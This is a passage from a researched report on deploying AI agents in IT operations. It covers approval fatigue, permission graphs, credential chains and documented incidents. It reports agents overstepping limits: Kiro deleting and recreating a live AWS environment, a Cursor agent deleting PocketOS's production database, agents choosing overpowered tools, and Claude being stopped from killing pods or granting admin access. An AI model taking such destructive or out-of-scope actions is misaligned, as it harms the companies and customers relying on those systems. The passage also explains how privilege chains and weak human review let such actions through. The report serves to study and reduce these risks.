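*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) is much larger, with 754 cases and 57 types of fault. It replays recorded snapshots of a broken system and tracks whether the agent named the right cause, and also whether it collected the right evidence, followed the dependencies between services and confirmed how the fault worked. These checks can distinguish a sound diagnosis from a lucky guess. A replay can't test whether a repair would have caused new damage, so a good score is better evidence for letting an agent investigate than for letting it act.

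Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's to reach the same target of 76% reliability. The second system probably gave better warning of which answers to doubt.

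Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, gave an example of a failure that looks convincing. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of earlier calculations to avoid repeating them for each new word of a reply. When the servers lose this cache, they must redo the work, and the number of requests on his graph roughly doubles at the moment errors appear. Each time he showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that traffic had grown and that he needed more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He could add the explanation to the agent's instructions, but he expected the agent to make the same kind of mistake in other situations.

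He added that a new colleague would immediately believe the wrong answer. Any approval step has this problem, because the person who approves a repair needs to know enough to reject it. The Kiro agent's Sunday report left open a similar choice, between a bug and a lack of capacity, and the engineer decided which it was.

Palcuie also described a case where Claude did well. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a burst of server errors, and it traced them to about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way and identified the pattern as fraud. He said he would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug.

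His doubts concern live services and the models of early 2026, and he expects later models to improve. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes another team at the company that uses Claude as the first responder when its software tests fail. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced this to a setting that somebody had switched on that morning. A wrong diagnosis of a test failure wastes engineers' time, but it is less likely to stop customers from using a product.

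### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop's agent has restarted web servers 1,000 times without a failure. The team wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

If each restart fails with probability *p*, and the restarts are independent, the chance of *n* clean restarts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

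(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 1,000 clean restarts, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the agent restarts servers 200 times a day, that rate would mean 0.6 failures a day, or about four a week. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 clean restarts are too few to rule out 0.3%.

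Four failed restarts a week might be acceptable. But the record provides almost no evidence about deletions, which can fail for different reasons than restarts and with very different results. If the agent had carried out 990 restarts and 10 deletions without a failure, the team could pool them and claim a bound of 0.3%. For the deletions alone, the bound is about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30% because it overshoots when *n* is small.) Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 deletions without a failure, or nearly 58 years at one a week.

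Microsoft's two to four weeks of observation look short by this measure. An agent that handles three matching alerts a day will handle 84 in four weeks. Even if it gets every one right, its failure rate could be as high as about 3.6%. The same limit applies to benchmarks. After a perfect score on the 20 tasks in Incident-Arena, the failure rate could be as high as about 14%, assuming the tasks resemble the company's own incidents.

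The calculation also depends on conditions that operations teams often break:

- Someone has to notice the failures. If people notice only half of them, the bound doubles.
- The trials have to be independent. A hundred restarts during one outage may amount to little more than one trial, because they share a cause.
- The agent has to stay the same. Thoughtworks replaced the models behind all its triage agents in September, and the Kiro team can change models by changing a setting. The old record may still be informative, but the new model has no clean trials of its own.

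### How people handle approval requests

Researchers call it "automation complacency" when people expect a machine to work without knowing whether it will. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) attributes it to excessive trust. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee agents, cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for faults. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but they did well when monitoring the system was their only task. An engineer who approves an agent's commands while doing other work has to divide their attention as the volunteers did, which makes failures harder to catch.

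The most detailed recent experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. As described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no harmful effect.)

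Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

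The experiment probably overstates how careless engineers are with their own systems, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command had no consequences for them. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to promote. Still, even three times the 13.6% catch rate would be poor. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

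Data on real use also suggest that people check less as trust grows. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in the year, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Users would approve most prompts anyway if most commands are safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may take plans more seriously because they see fewer of them, or they may disagree with them more often.

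Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to allow certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program.

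As people gain experience with AI agents, they seem to approve fewer actions individually. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber puts the share at over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder described the increase as small. These users seem to have moved from checking every step to intervening when something looked wrong. That is fine for draft code, but if the agent deletes a database, intervening afterward is too late.

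These figures come from programmers. Teams that run live systems may be more careful, but poorly designed approval prompts can cause problems for them too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

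A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Some products use past approvals to adjust future permissions, and Microsoft suggests that its customers do much the same by hand. If people approve nearly everything, a team that does this will automate whatever the agent proposes most often.

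### The case for fewer approvals

The simplest argument for removing an approval step is that it saves time. Palcuie mentioned that an engineer may need five to ten minutes to reach a computer after a page. In one of Microsoft's examples, restarting an application takes it down for 30 to 60 seconds. If the agent has found the right fix, a ten-minute wait for approval makes up most of the outage. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* cites research suggesting that automation may handle time-critical failures better than people, but that people should take over in most other cases.

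Approvals also wear people out. Palcuie said on-call work takes away from sleep, attention and relationships, and recalled rotations in which an engineer was up at 3 a.m. and again at 4:30, then had to look presentable at a morning meeting. If an agent wakes her to approve a routine restart, she'll have less attention left for a request that could erase the backups.

That second argument favours removing many approvals while keeping a few. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a week, of which 95 are restarts and five could destroy data. If the team lets the restarts run without approval, the engineer sees only five requests and can spend several minutes on each. She may still approve some carelessly, but she is more likely to review each one properly than if she had a hundred. *Let the Agent Do It?* also proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so that reversible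 and irreversible changes don't look equally risky.

Software can also do the checking. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier checks Claude's actions, the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company says the classifier has stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) in its own systems, and from creating a role with full administrative control when asked for read-only access to billing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

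They may become worse at doing so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an "irony of automation" in which people get the least practice at the rare, difficult cases where their judgement matters most. Palcuie worries that senior engineers will lose their skills and that junior ones will never get to learn on the easy incidents. Google's *AI in SRE* takes nearly the opposite view, calling it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work. Google wants its engineers to design guardrails and govern the agents instead. Those engineers would still need to know how a rollback can go wrong, which most have until now learned by doing rollbacks themselves.

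## How links between systems enlarge the damage of one mistake

When an agent makes a bad change and nobody catches it, the damage depends on which other systems the agent can reach from the one it changed. A harmless-looking permission may let it into a machine that holds a password, and the password may open the main database. Companies usually review permissions one at a time, which makes such routes hard to spot.

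### A map of who can control what

The routes are easier to find if a company maps them as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each identity, machine, service and data store is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if X can change Y, act as Y, or read Y's credential. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) uses such a graph to study a large organisation's network, and every arrow in it means that the first point can control the second.

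An agent's reach includes every point that a chain of arrows connects to its identity. (It also includes data the agent can only read, but the map leaves that out unless the data contains a credential, because ordinary data doesn't lead anywhere else.) A simple search finds all of these points:

1. Start a list with the agent's identity.
2. Take the oldest unchecked entry and add everything its arrows point to, skipping whatever is already on the list.
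3. Repeat until no unchecked entries are left.

Programmers call this a breadth-first search. It follows each arrow only once, so it is quick even on a map with millions of them.

A list of the agent's direct permissions covers only the first round of the search. In an example that comes with NCC Group's *Principal Mapper*, a free tool that draws such maps for AWS accounts, a user can't read a certain file but can start a virtual machine that can. The user's direct permissions include starting machines, but the list doesn't show that this gives the user a way to reach the file. According to SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a similar tool, such chains tend to survive policy reviews because no single step in a typical chain is interesting on its own.

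Closing a route doesn't always undo what the agent gained from it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that information an agent has read stays in its working memory after the agent gives up permission to read it. An agent that reads a password at nine and loses access to the file at ten may still have the password at eleven.

Drawing the arrows correctly is harder than searching them. AWS grants a request only if at least one relevant policy allows it and none denies it, so the mapping software has to evaluate all the policies together. Some permissions also let an identity edit permissions, so the map can change while the agent is using it. One step may add an arrow and another may remove one, so the order of the steps matters. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit,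 2023) accounts for this by searching possible states of the whole account. In under a minute, the program it describes found routes of up to five steps in accounts with hundreds of resources.

A team might ask a general-purpose AI agent what an identity can reach. Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, tested this approach with 28 questions about a real company's AWS accounts. In one case, Claude Code reported that no bucket policies existed (a bucket is a container for stored files, and its policy controls who can open it). It had checked only 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets, and 65 buckets in the account had a policy that let any identity read them. Even a random sample of 40 would have had about a 59% chance of missing all 65.

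Goldberg's team works for a company that sells a pre-built map of this kind, and the study compares that product with two coding agents. Weighted by importance, the product found 55% of everything the three systems found between them, compared with 34% for Claude Code and 28% for OpenAI's Codex. The true shares are probably lower, since nobody counted what all three systems missed. But the study is right that underestimating an identity's reach is the worst error here, because a team that thinks an identity has little reach will leave it until last.

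### Forty services and three agents

Suppose the online shop has grown to 40 services (separate programs for payments, search, stock and so on) and runs three agents. The monitoring agent can read logs from all 40 services but can't change any of the services. The deployment agent can release new software to 12 of them through the deployment pipeline. The console agent can edit the settings of eight, including four that the deployment agent can also update.

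To save time, the shop replaces the three with one agent that holds all three connections. This agent can change 12 + 8 − 4 = 16 services. (Assume that no service holds a credential for another. If any did, the number could be higher.)

The pipeline can also read a shared secrets store, where the shop keeps an administrator password for each of its 40 services. Because the agent can change what the pipeline runs, it could use the pipeline to get those passwords and log in to every service as an administrator.

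| Agent | Services it can change |
|---|---|
| Monitoring agent | 0 |
| Deployment agent, direct permissions only | 12 |
| Console agent | 8 |
| One agent with all three connections | 16 |
| The same agent, if the pipeline can read the secrets store | 40 |

The agent's direct permissions are the same in the last two rows. An administrator who reviewed them would count 16 services both times.

The number rose to 40 because the pipeline has access to the store, not because the agents were merged. The old deployment agent could already have changed all 40 by the same route, so splitting the merged agent back into three would still leave one agent able to do so. Removing the pipeline's access to the store would bring the merged agent back to 16. If the pipeline needs passwords for its own 12 services, the shop can put those in a smaller store.

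Pipelines often enlarge the damage of a mistake. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls them "privilege amplification" mechanisms. An agent may run in an isolated environment with almost no permissions, yet the jobs it starts run elsewhere with production credentials. Parkinson's team cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

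The monitoring agent's zero is also uncertain because, as Goel notes, a failing pipeline job can write an access key into its error log. An agent that reads the log then has the key, even though nobody gave it permission to change anything.

### Chains of credentials

The best measurement of how far such chains extend predates AI agents. Dunagan and his colleagues at Microsoft mapped an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using eight and a half days of login records from March 2007. Their map had about 352,000 points and 4.5 million arrows.

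The chains came from ordinary administration. When someone logs in to a machine, the machine keeps a temporary credential to make requests on that person's behalf. Anyone who controls the machine can use the credential too. If the person also administers other machines, whoever has the credential can control those machines and use the credentials of everyone logged in to them.

The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could have taken control of more than 1,000 others. This count assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. If instead no login ever recurred and every credential disappeared immediately, an intruder starting from a typical machine could still have reached over 700 others within a day.

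Dunagan and colleagues blame these unplanned connections on an accumulation of "locally reasonable decisions" to grant privileges. For example, someone gives a large existing group access to one machine for a presentation, then forgets to remove that access.

They then used the map to choose which arrows to cut. Their software looked for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the map into large separate pieces, and it learned from each round which changes an administrator would accept. In ten rounds it proposed 9,000 changes, of which 1,745 were practical under the researchers' guidelines. Making those changes would have cut the number of starting machines that led to more than 1,000 others by 96%, from 981 to 41. Choosing the changes took less than three hours.

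Simpler rules did much worse. Removing the privileges of 167 groups that combined many members with many machines left 503 dangerous starting points. Restricting the most powerful accounts to one machine each left 776, and doing both left 240. Those rules treated each group or account separately, much as an ordinary permission review does.

The study covers one organisation and is nearly 20 years old, so its percentages may not apply to a modern cloud account. It also assumes an intruder who searches for chains on purpose, whereas a mistaken agent has to come across one while doing something else.

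Some evidence suggests that agents use more power than a task requires. Goel gave a simple agent a task that needed only file tools, and in four of ten runs it used a command line instead. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Parkinson and colleagues cite a larger test with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 models chose an overpowered tool more than 30% of the time. Choosing an overpowered tool is different from taking someone else's password, but an incident at the software company PocketOS, described with the other documented failures, involved a real credential chain.

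### The confused deputy

A program that holds a permission for a good reason can also do damage by using it on behalf of someone who doesn't have that permission. In *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, Hardy tells the story that gave this problem its name.

Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. One of its programs was a compiler, which turns code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its home directory. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, even though the user did not, so it wrote its notes over the billing records and Tymshare lost them.

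It is hard to say which part was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy says it became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging notes would give the compiler a capability for the file where it should write them. No user could give it a capability for the billing file without already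 having access to that file.

An operations agent that serves a whole company has the same problem as the compiler. Suppose a junior developer at the shop can't edit the payments database. She asks the agent to clear some stuck orders, and it deletes them using its own role. The database accepts the request because the agent is allowed to make it. Goel describes this problem in company-wide assistants that can open code or services their users can't. One remedy is to have the agent act with the user's permissions, much as Azure SRE Agent can borrow an administrator's permissions for a single action.

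An agent also takes direction from more sources than a compiler does, because untrusted text in a log can steer it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes keeping two maps. One shows what authority the agent has and who delegated it, and the other shows where the information behind a proposed action came from. Both would be checked at the moment of action. For example, the agent might be allowed to delete stuck orders when the payments team asks, but not because of a sentence in an old support ticket.

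### Expected harm

A company can estimate what an agent's mistakes will cost with a simple formula:

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × average loss per error

Suppose the shop's separate agents make a total of 1,000 changes a month, and 2% are wrong. If the average error costs $500 to fix, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $10,000 a month.

Then the shop merges them. The new agent can compare error logs with recent releases and settings, so its error rate falls to 1%. Most of its errors still cost $500, but one in 100 spreads through several services and costs $100,000. The average loss per error is 0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $100,000, or about $1,500. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1,500 = $15,000 a month. The merged agent makes half as many errors, but their total cost is 50% higher.

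To find the break-even point, set the two products equal. With *N* for decisions, *e* for the error rate and *L* for the average loss, linking pays for itself only if

*L*(new) / *L*(old) < (*N*(old) × *e*(old)) / (*N*(new) × *e*(new))

In the shop's case the right side is 2, so the average loss can double to $1,000 before linking leaves the shop worse off. The average reaches $1,000 when the rare error costs about $50,500. At the actual average of $1,500, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.67% to break even. If the shop gives the new agent more work, say 1,500 changes a month, the break-even average loss drops to about $667.

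The shop would have trouble noticing this from its own records. The merged agent makes about ten errors a month, so the chance of at least one expensive error in a given month is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%. In nine months out of ten, errors cost about $5,000, half of what they used to. A manager who reviewed the first six months would probably conclude that the merger had succeeded, and might connect the agent to another system.

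These numbers are invented. A real company can count its agent's decisions and estimate a rough error rate by checking a sample of them, but the average loss depends mostly on errors that haven't happened yet. The map of permissions shows how bad such an error could be, but not how likely it is. In an average, one loss of $1 million also counts the same as 1,000 losses of $1,000, although a small company may not survive a single $1 million loss.

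### Speed, irreversibility and late detection

The damage from one error depends partly on how fast the agent works. Suppose an agent wrongly decides that every service needs a certain setting and starts applying it. The number of services it changes is its speed multiplied by the time until someone stops it, up to the number it can reach.

An engineer who makes the same mistake by hand might change one service every five minutes. If a colleague stops her after ten minutes, she has changed two, and it makes little difference whether she had access to 16 or 40. An agent that changes one service every five seconds gets through 16 in 80 seconds and 40 in 200 seconds, so it finishes well before a colleague intervenes at ten minutes. A fast agent's mistake therefore affects every service it can access, unless something other than a person slows it down.

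The difficulty of recovering from a mistake depends partly on whether the action can be reversed. If the agent applied a wrong setting to 40 services, a script could restore the old values, perhaps in a few minutes. If it deleted 40 databases, recovery would depend on the backups, and if it emailed a customer list to the wrong address, the shop couldn't undo the disclosure. OpenAI advises companies to work out before deployment which outcomes they couldn't reverse and which they would struggle to detect.

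Those two lists overlap, because an error that nobody detects for long enough can become irreversible. Suppose the agent shortens how long the shop keeps its order records, and a nightly job then deletes the older ones. No alarm goes off, since everything customers use still works. If the shop keeps each nightly backup for 14 days, the finance team can still recover the old records from the earliest backups on day 10, but by day 20 every remaining backup dates from after the deletion. A late repair can also lose more good data, because restoring an old copy of a database can wipe out the orders that came in after it.

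Backups help only if they survive the mistake. A failure domain is a group of systems that one fault or one identity can take down together. Suppose the shop has a 1% chance each year of losing its main database and a 1% chance of losing the backup. If the two losses are independent, the chance of both in the same year is one in 10,000. But if the database and backup share a failure domain because a single identity can delete both, and any mistake that deletes one also deletes the other, the chance is one in 100.

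Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a database incident in which the live data and the recovery data shared a failure domain. She adds that a warning in the agent's instructions does not remove any of its capabilities. The map of permissions can be used to check for this problem. If a search from an agent's identity finds both the database and its backups, they share a failure domain.

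### When two correct decisions conflict

Some failures can happen without any single agent making a wrong decision. Suppose the shop has enough traffic to fully occupy eight servers but runs ten, so each is 80% busy. One agent manages performance and doubles the number of servers whenever they are more than 70% busy. That makes 20 servers, each 40% busy. Another agent manages costs and halves the number whenever they are less than 50% busy, which brings it back to ten, and the cycle can repeat all night.

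Each agent applied a sensible rule to an accurate measurement. Any number of servers from 12 to 16 would satisfy both rules, but doubling and halving from ten never gives a number in that range. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) warns of the same pattern in telephone networks, where a surge in traffic can prompt separate controllers to change the routes, the computing capacity and the radio capacity at once. Each controller then reacts to the others' changes.

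Timing can also decide which agent's change lasts. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) describes one agent trying to remove a virtual machine permanently while another tries to replace it by deleting it and building a new one. If the replacing agent deletes the machine first, the removing agent's request fails, and it retries until it deletes the replacement. If the removing agent deletes the machine first, the replacing agent finds it gone and builds a new one anyway. The error message doesn't mention the other agent. If it did, the agents could change their plans instead of blindly retrying.

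Agents can also disagree because they have read different information. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two repair agents receive the same alert but look up different deployment records. One concludes that returning to the previous software version is safe, while the other concludes that it would break a database change. In another example, an agent that removes idle test machines to save money deletes an undocumented standby that the company would need in an emergency. The agent stayed within its permissions, and no record available to it explained what the machine was for.

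These examples are hypothetical, but the problem occurs in practice. *CoAgent* (2026) cites an audit of more than 200 recorded runs by groups of AI agents. More than a third of the failures came from poor coordination between agents, a category that includes two agents unknowingly working on the same resource.

The clearest case in live infrastructure involved ordinary automation. Many other AWS services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. One AWS program plans how to spread traffic across DynamoDB's machines, and others, called enactors, update the directory to match its plans. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the affected region had three enactors, one for each group of data centres, so that losing one wouldn't stop the updates.

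In October 2025, one AWS enactor, a program that applies DNS plans, fell behind while applying an old plan. Another enactor applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow enactor overwrote the newer plan just as the cleanup ran, and programs could no longer find DynamoDB. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion piece by the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro, says that both systems were working correctly. InfoQ (2025) reported that AWS blamed a latent defect in the automation. Both accounts can be right, because each program followed its own rules, but the rules didn't cover that sequence of events.

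The outage also spread well beyond the directory entry. DynamoDB had raised error rates for just under three hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. Customers had trouble starting new virtual machines, and some of the load balancers that distribute traffic were dropping connections until the following afternoon. A map of permissions wouldn't predict this, because it shows what an agent can change and not what depends on the thing it changes. For that a company needs a second map, of which services rely on which. (Some of those dependencies cross from one organisation to another.)

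Vaccaro expects such conflicts to multiply as companies add agents. The number of pairs that could conflict grows quickly, from three among three agents to 66 among 12, although many pairs will never touch the same system.

Conflicts between agents are one reason to merge them. A single agent in charge of both performance and costs could settle on 14 servers and keep that number. But it would need the permissions of both agents, so its mistakes could reach further. The shop could instead let the two agents see each other's plans while keeping their permissions separate.

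### What wide access is worth

Companies link systems because it can shorten outages. An agent that can read the logs, see the latest release and undo it doesn't have to wait for anyone. Vaccaro lists faster response among the benefits of such agents but gives no figures.

In the invented example, merging the shop's agents added $5,000 a month in expected harm, so the merger has to save more than that to be worthwhile. If the shop has four outages a month and the merged agent shortens each by ten minutes, the merger saves 40 minutes of downtime, which is worth more than $5,000 only if each minute costs more than $125. A shop that loses $1,000 a minute would save $40,000 a month and should probably accept the extra risk, provided it could survive an occasional expensive error. For an internal tool whose downtime costs $20 a minute, the merger would save $800 a month and add $5,000 in expected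 harm.

The shop may be able to get much of that benefit without the wider power to make changes. Diagnosis is a large part of many outages, and it mostly requires reading, which is why the Kiro team's agent can work with read-only access. In the 40-service example, the monitoring connection covers every service without increasing the number the agent can change, as long as the agent can't read the secrets store or logs that contain passwords.

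An agent that can read data from many systems but change only its own services would still have to wait for a person when the repair lies elsewhere. The shop can count how many of its past outages were of this kind and estimate what the wait would have cost.

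## What documented failures show

The shop's losses are invented because few companies publish what their agents have broken. Two exceptions are an outage at AWS in December 2025 and the deletion of a database at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. Enough is known about both incidents to examine what went wrong, though the people involved in each disagree about it.

### The Cost Explorer outage

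In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, stopped working in part of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) was the first public report that an AI agent was involved.

His four sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. It's unclear what the original issue was, how engineers restored the service, or why that took 13 hours if the agent planned to rebuild what it had deleted.

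Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before it pushes it, according to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer running it, and a human error had made those permissions wider than expected.

Quinn (2026), a consultant on cloud costs, describes the action in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* as a "teardown-and-replace" in CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, but doesn't give a source. If he's right, the agent may not have set out to delete a live service, because a small edit to an infrastructure file can trigger a rebuild, as in Yang and colleagues' virtual-machine task.

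Amazon replied in a blog post on 20 February, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, without saying how long it lasted, and affected one service in one of its 39 regions. No customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

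Quinn thinks counting regions makes the outage look smaller than it was. He says it took down Cost Explorer for AWS's whole mainland China partition, a group of regions that AWS keeps separate from the rest of its cloud.

The newspaper's sources described at least two outages, and TechTarget noted that the report also implicated Amazon Q, another of the company's AI assistants. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false" in its post. But GeekWire pointed out that Amazon had acknowledged a second incident to the Financial Times, while saying that it didn't affect a "customer-facing AWS service". A second incident probably did occur, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

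Outsiders can't check much of this. Rosner-Uddin reported that Amazon wrote an internal review of the December outage, but AWS commits to a public summary only when a problem has "broad and significant customer impact", and an outage of a cost tool in one region falls well short of that. The public evidence therefore consists of accounts from anonymous employees and statements from Amazon, which sells Kiro. Both agree that an AI tool was involved, the role was too broad and the service went down.

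### Access error or AI error

Amazon described the misconfigured role as "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool" or with a manual action. One way to test this claim is to ask what a script or a person with the same role would probably have done.

A script would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that step into it or a bug had triggered it.

An engineer could have made the agent's mistake. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal repair on a test system, and an engineer who mistook the live system for a test one might have done it without hesitating. If the deletion came from an edit to an infrastructure file, an engineer could also easily have missed that the edit would cause it. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the service would probably have tried a smaller fix first or asked a colleague.

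So the outage seems to have depended on both the broad role and the agent's choice. AWS would have refused the request if the role had been narrower, and even with the same role, most engineers and nearly all scripts would probably have left the environment in place that day. Amazon is right that the same thing could happen without AI, but that doesn't show how often it would.

Suppose engineers with this role wrongly delete a live environment twice in 10,000 repairs, and agents with the same role do so 20 times in 10,000 similar repairs. Narrowing the role would prevent all 22 deletions, so Amazon would be right about the remedy. But if the role stayed broad, replacing the engineers with agents would cause ten times as many outages, and the newspaper's sources would be right to worry about the agent. "Coincidence" would be a fair description only if the two rates were about the same. Amazon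 says its tools are no more prone to mistakes than people, according to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), but neither of Amazon's public statements compares their error rates.

An engineer may have approved Kiro's request to make the deletion, perhaps without reading it closely. Or someone may have switched off Kiro's authorisation requests, in which case nobody knew about the deletion beforehand. Amazon could call either one user error, but a clearer request might have helped only in the first case.

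Practitioners who spoke to LeadDev mostly treated the outage as a permissions problem. Kashif Nazir, an architect at the software firm Cloudhouse, said the scarier problem was agents receiving "permissions no one properly thought through". LeadDev wrote that Amazon's explanation was probably true in a technical sense, but that responsibility blurs as engineers turn from authors into supervisors.

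### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Three weeks after the dispute over Kiro, Amazon was in another dispute with the Financial Times. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week. In the worst, customers could not check out or see their account details and product prices for about six hours. Amazon blamed that incident on a faulty software deployment.

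The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The removal might have been meant to avoid embarrassment or to correct a mistake.

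Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the engineering team's error then spread further than the company's systems should have allowed.

The two accounts may not conflict, because they cover different periods. Roytburg reports that the original note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers about one week in March. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to earlier incidents and hardly at all to the ones in March. Some engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages.

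For the March outages, the public evidence supports an AI role in one incident, and only as an adviser. It's unclear whether that incident was the six-hour outage. The person who made the change used their own access, so limiting the AI tool's permissions wouldn't have helped. A read-only agent can still contribute to an outage if an engineer acts on its wrong answer.

Amazon also said in its statement that this incident's cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the bad advice. Quinn called it "not the defense Amazon thinks it is". In Amazon's favour, the wiki could have misled a person who read it directly. But that person might have noticed the page's age, which an AI tool's summary can leave out.

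### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customers. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* confirms the date. The next day, Crane described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

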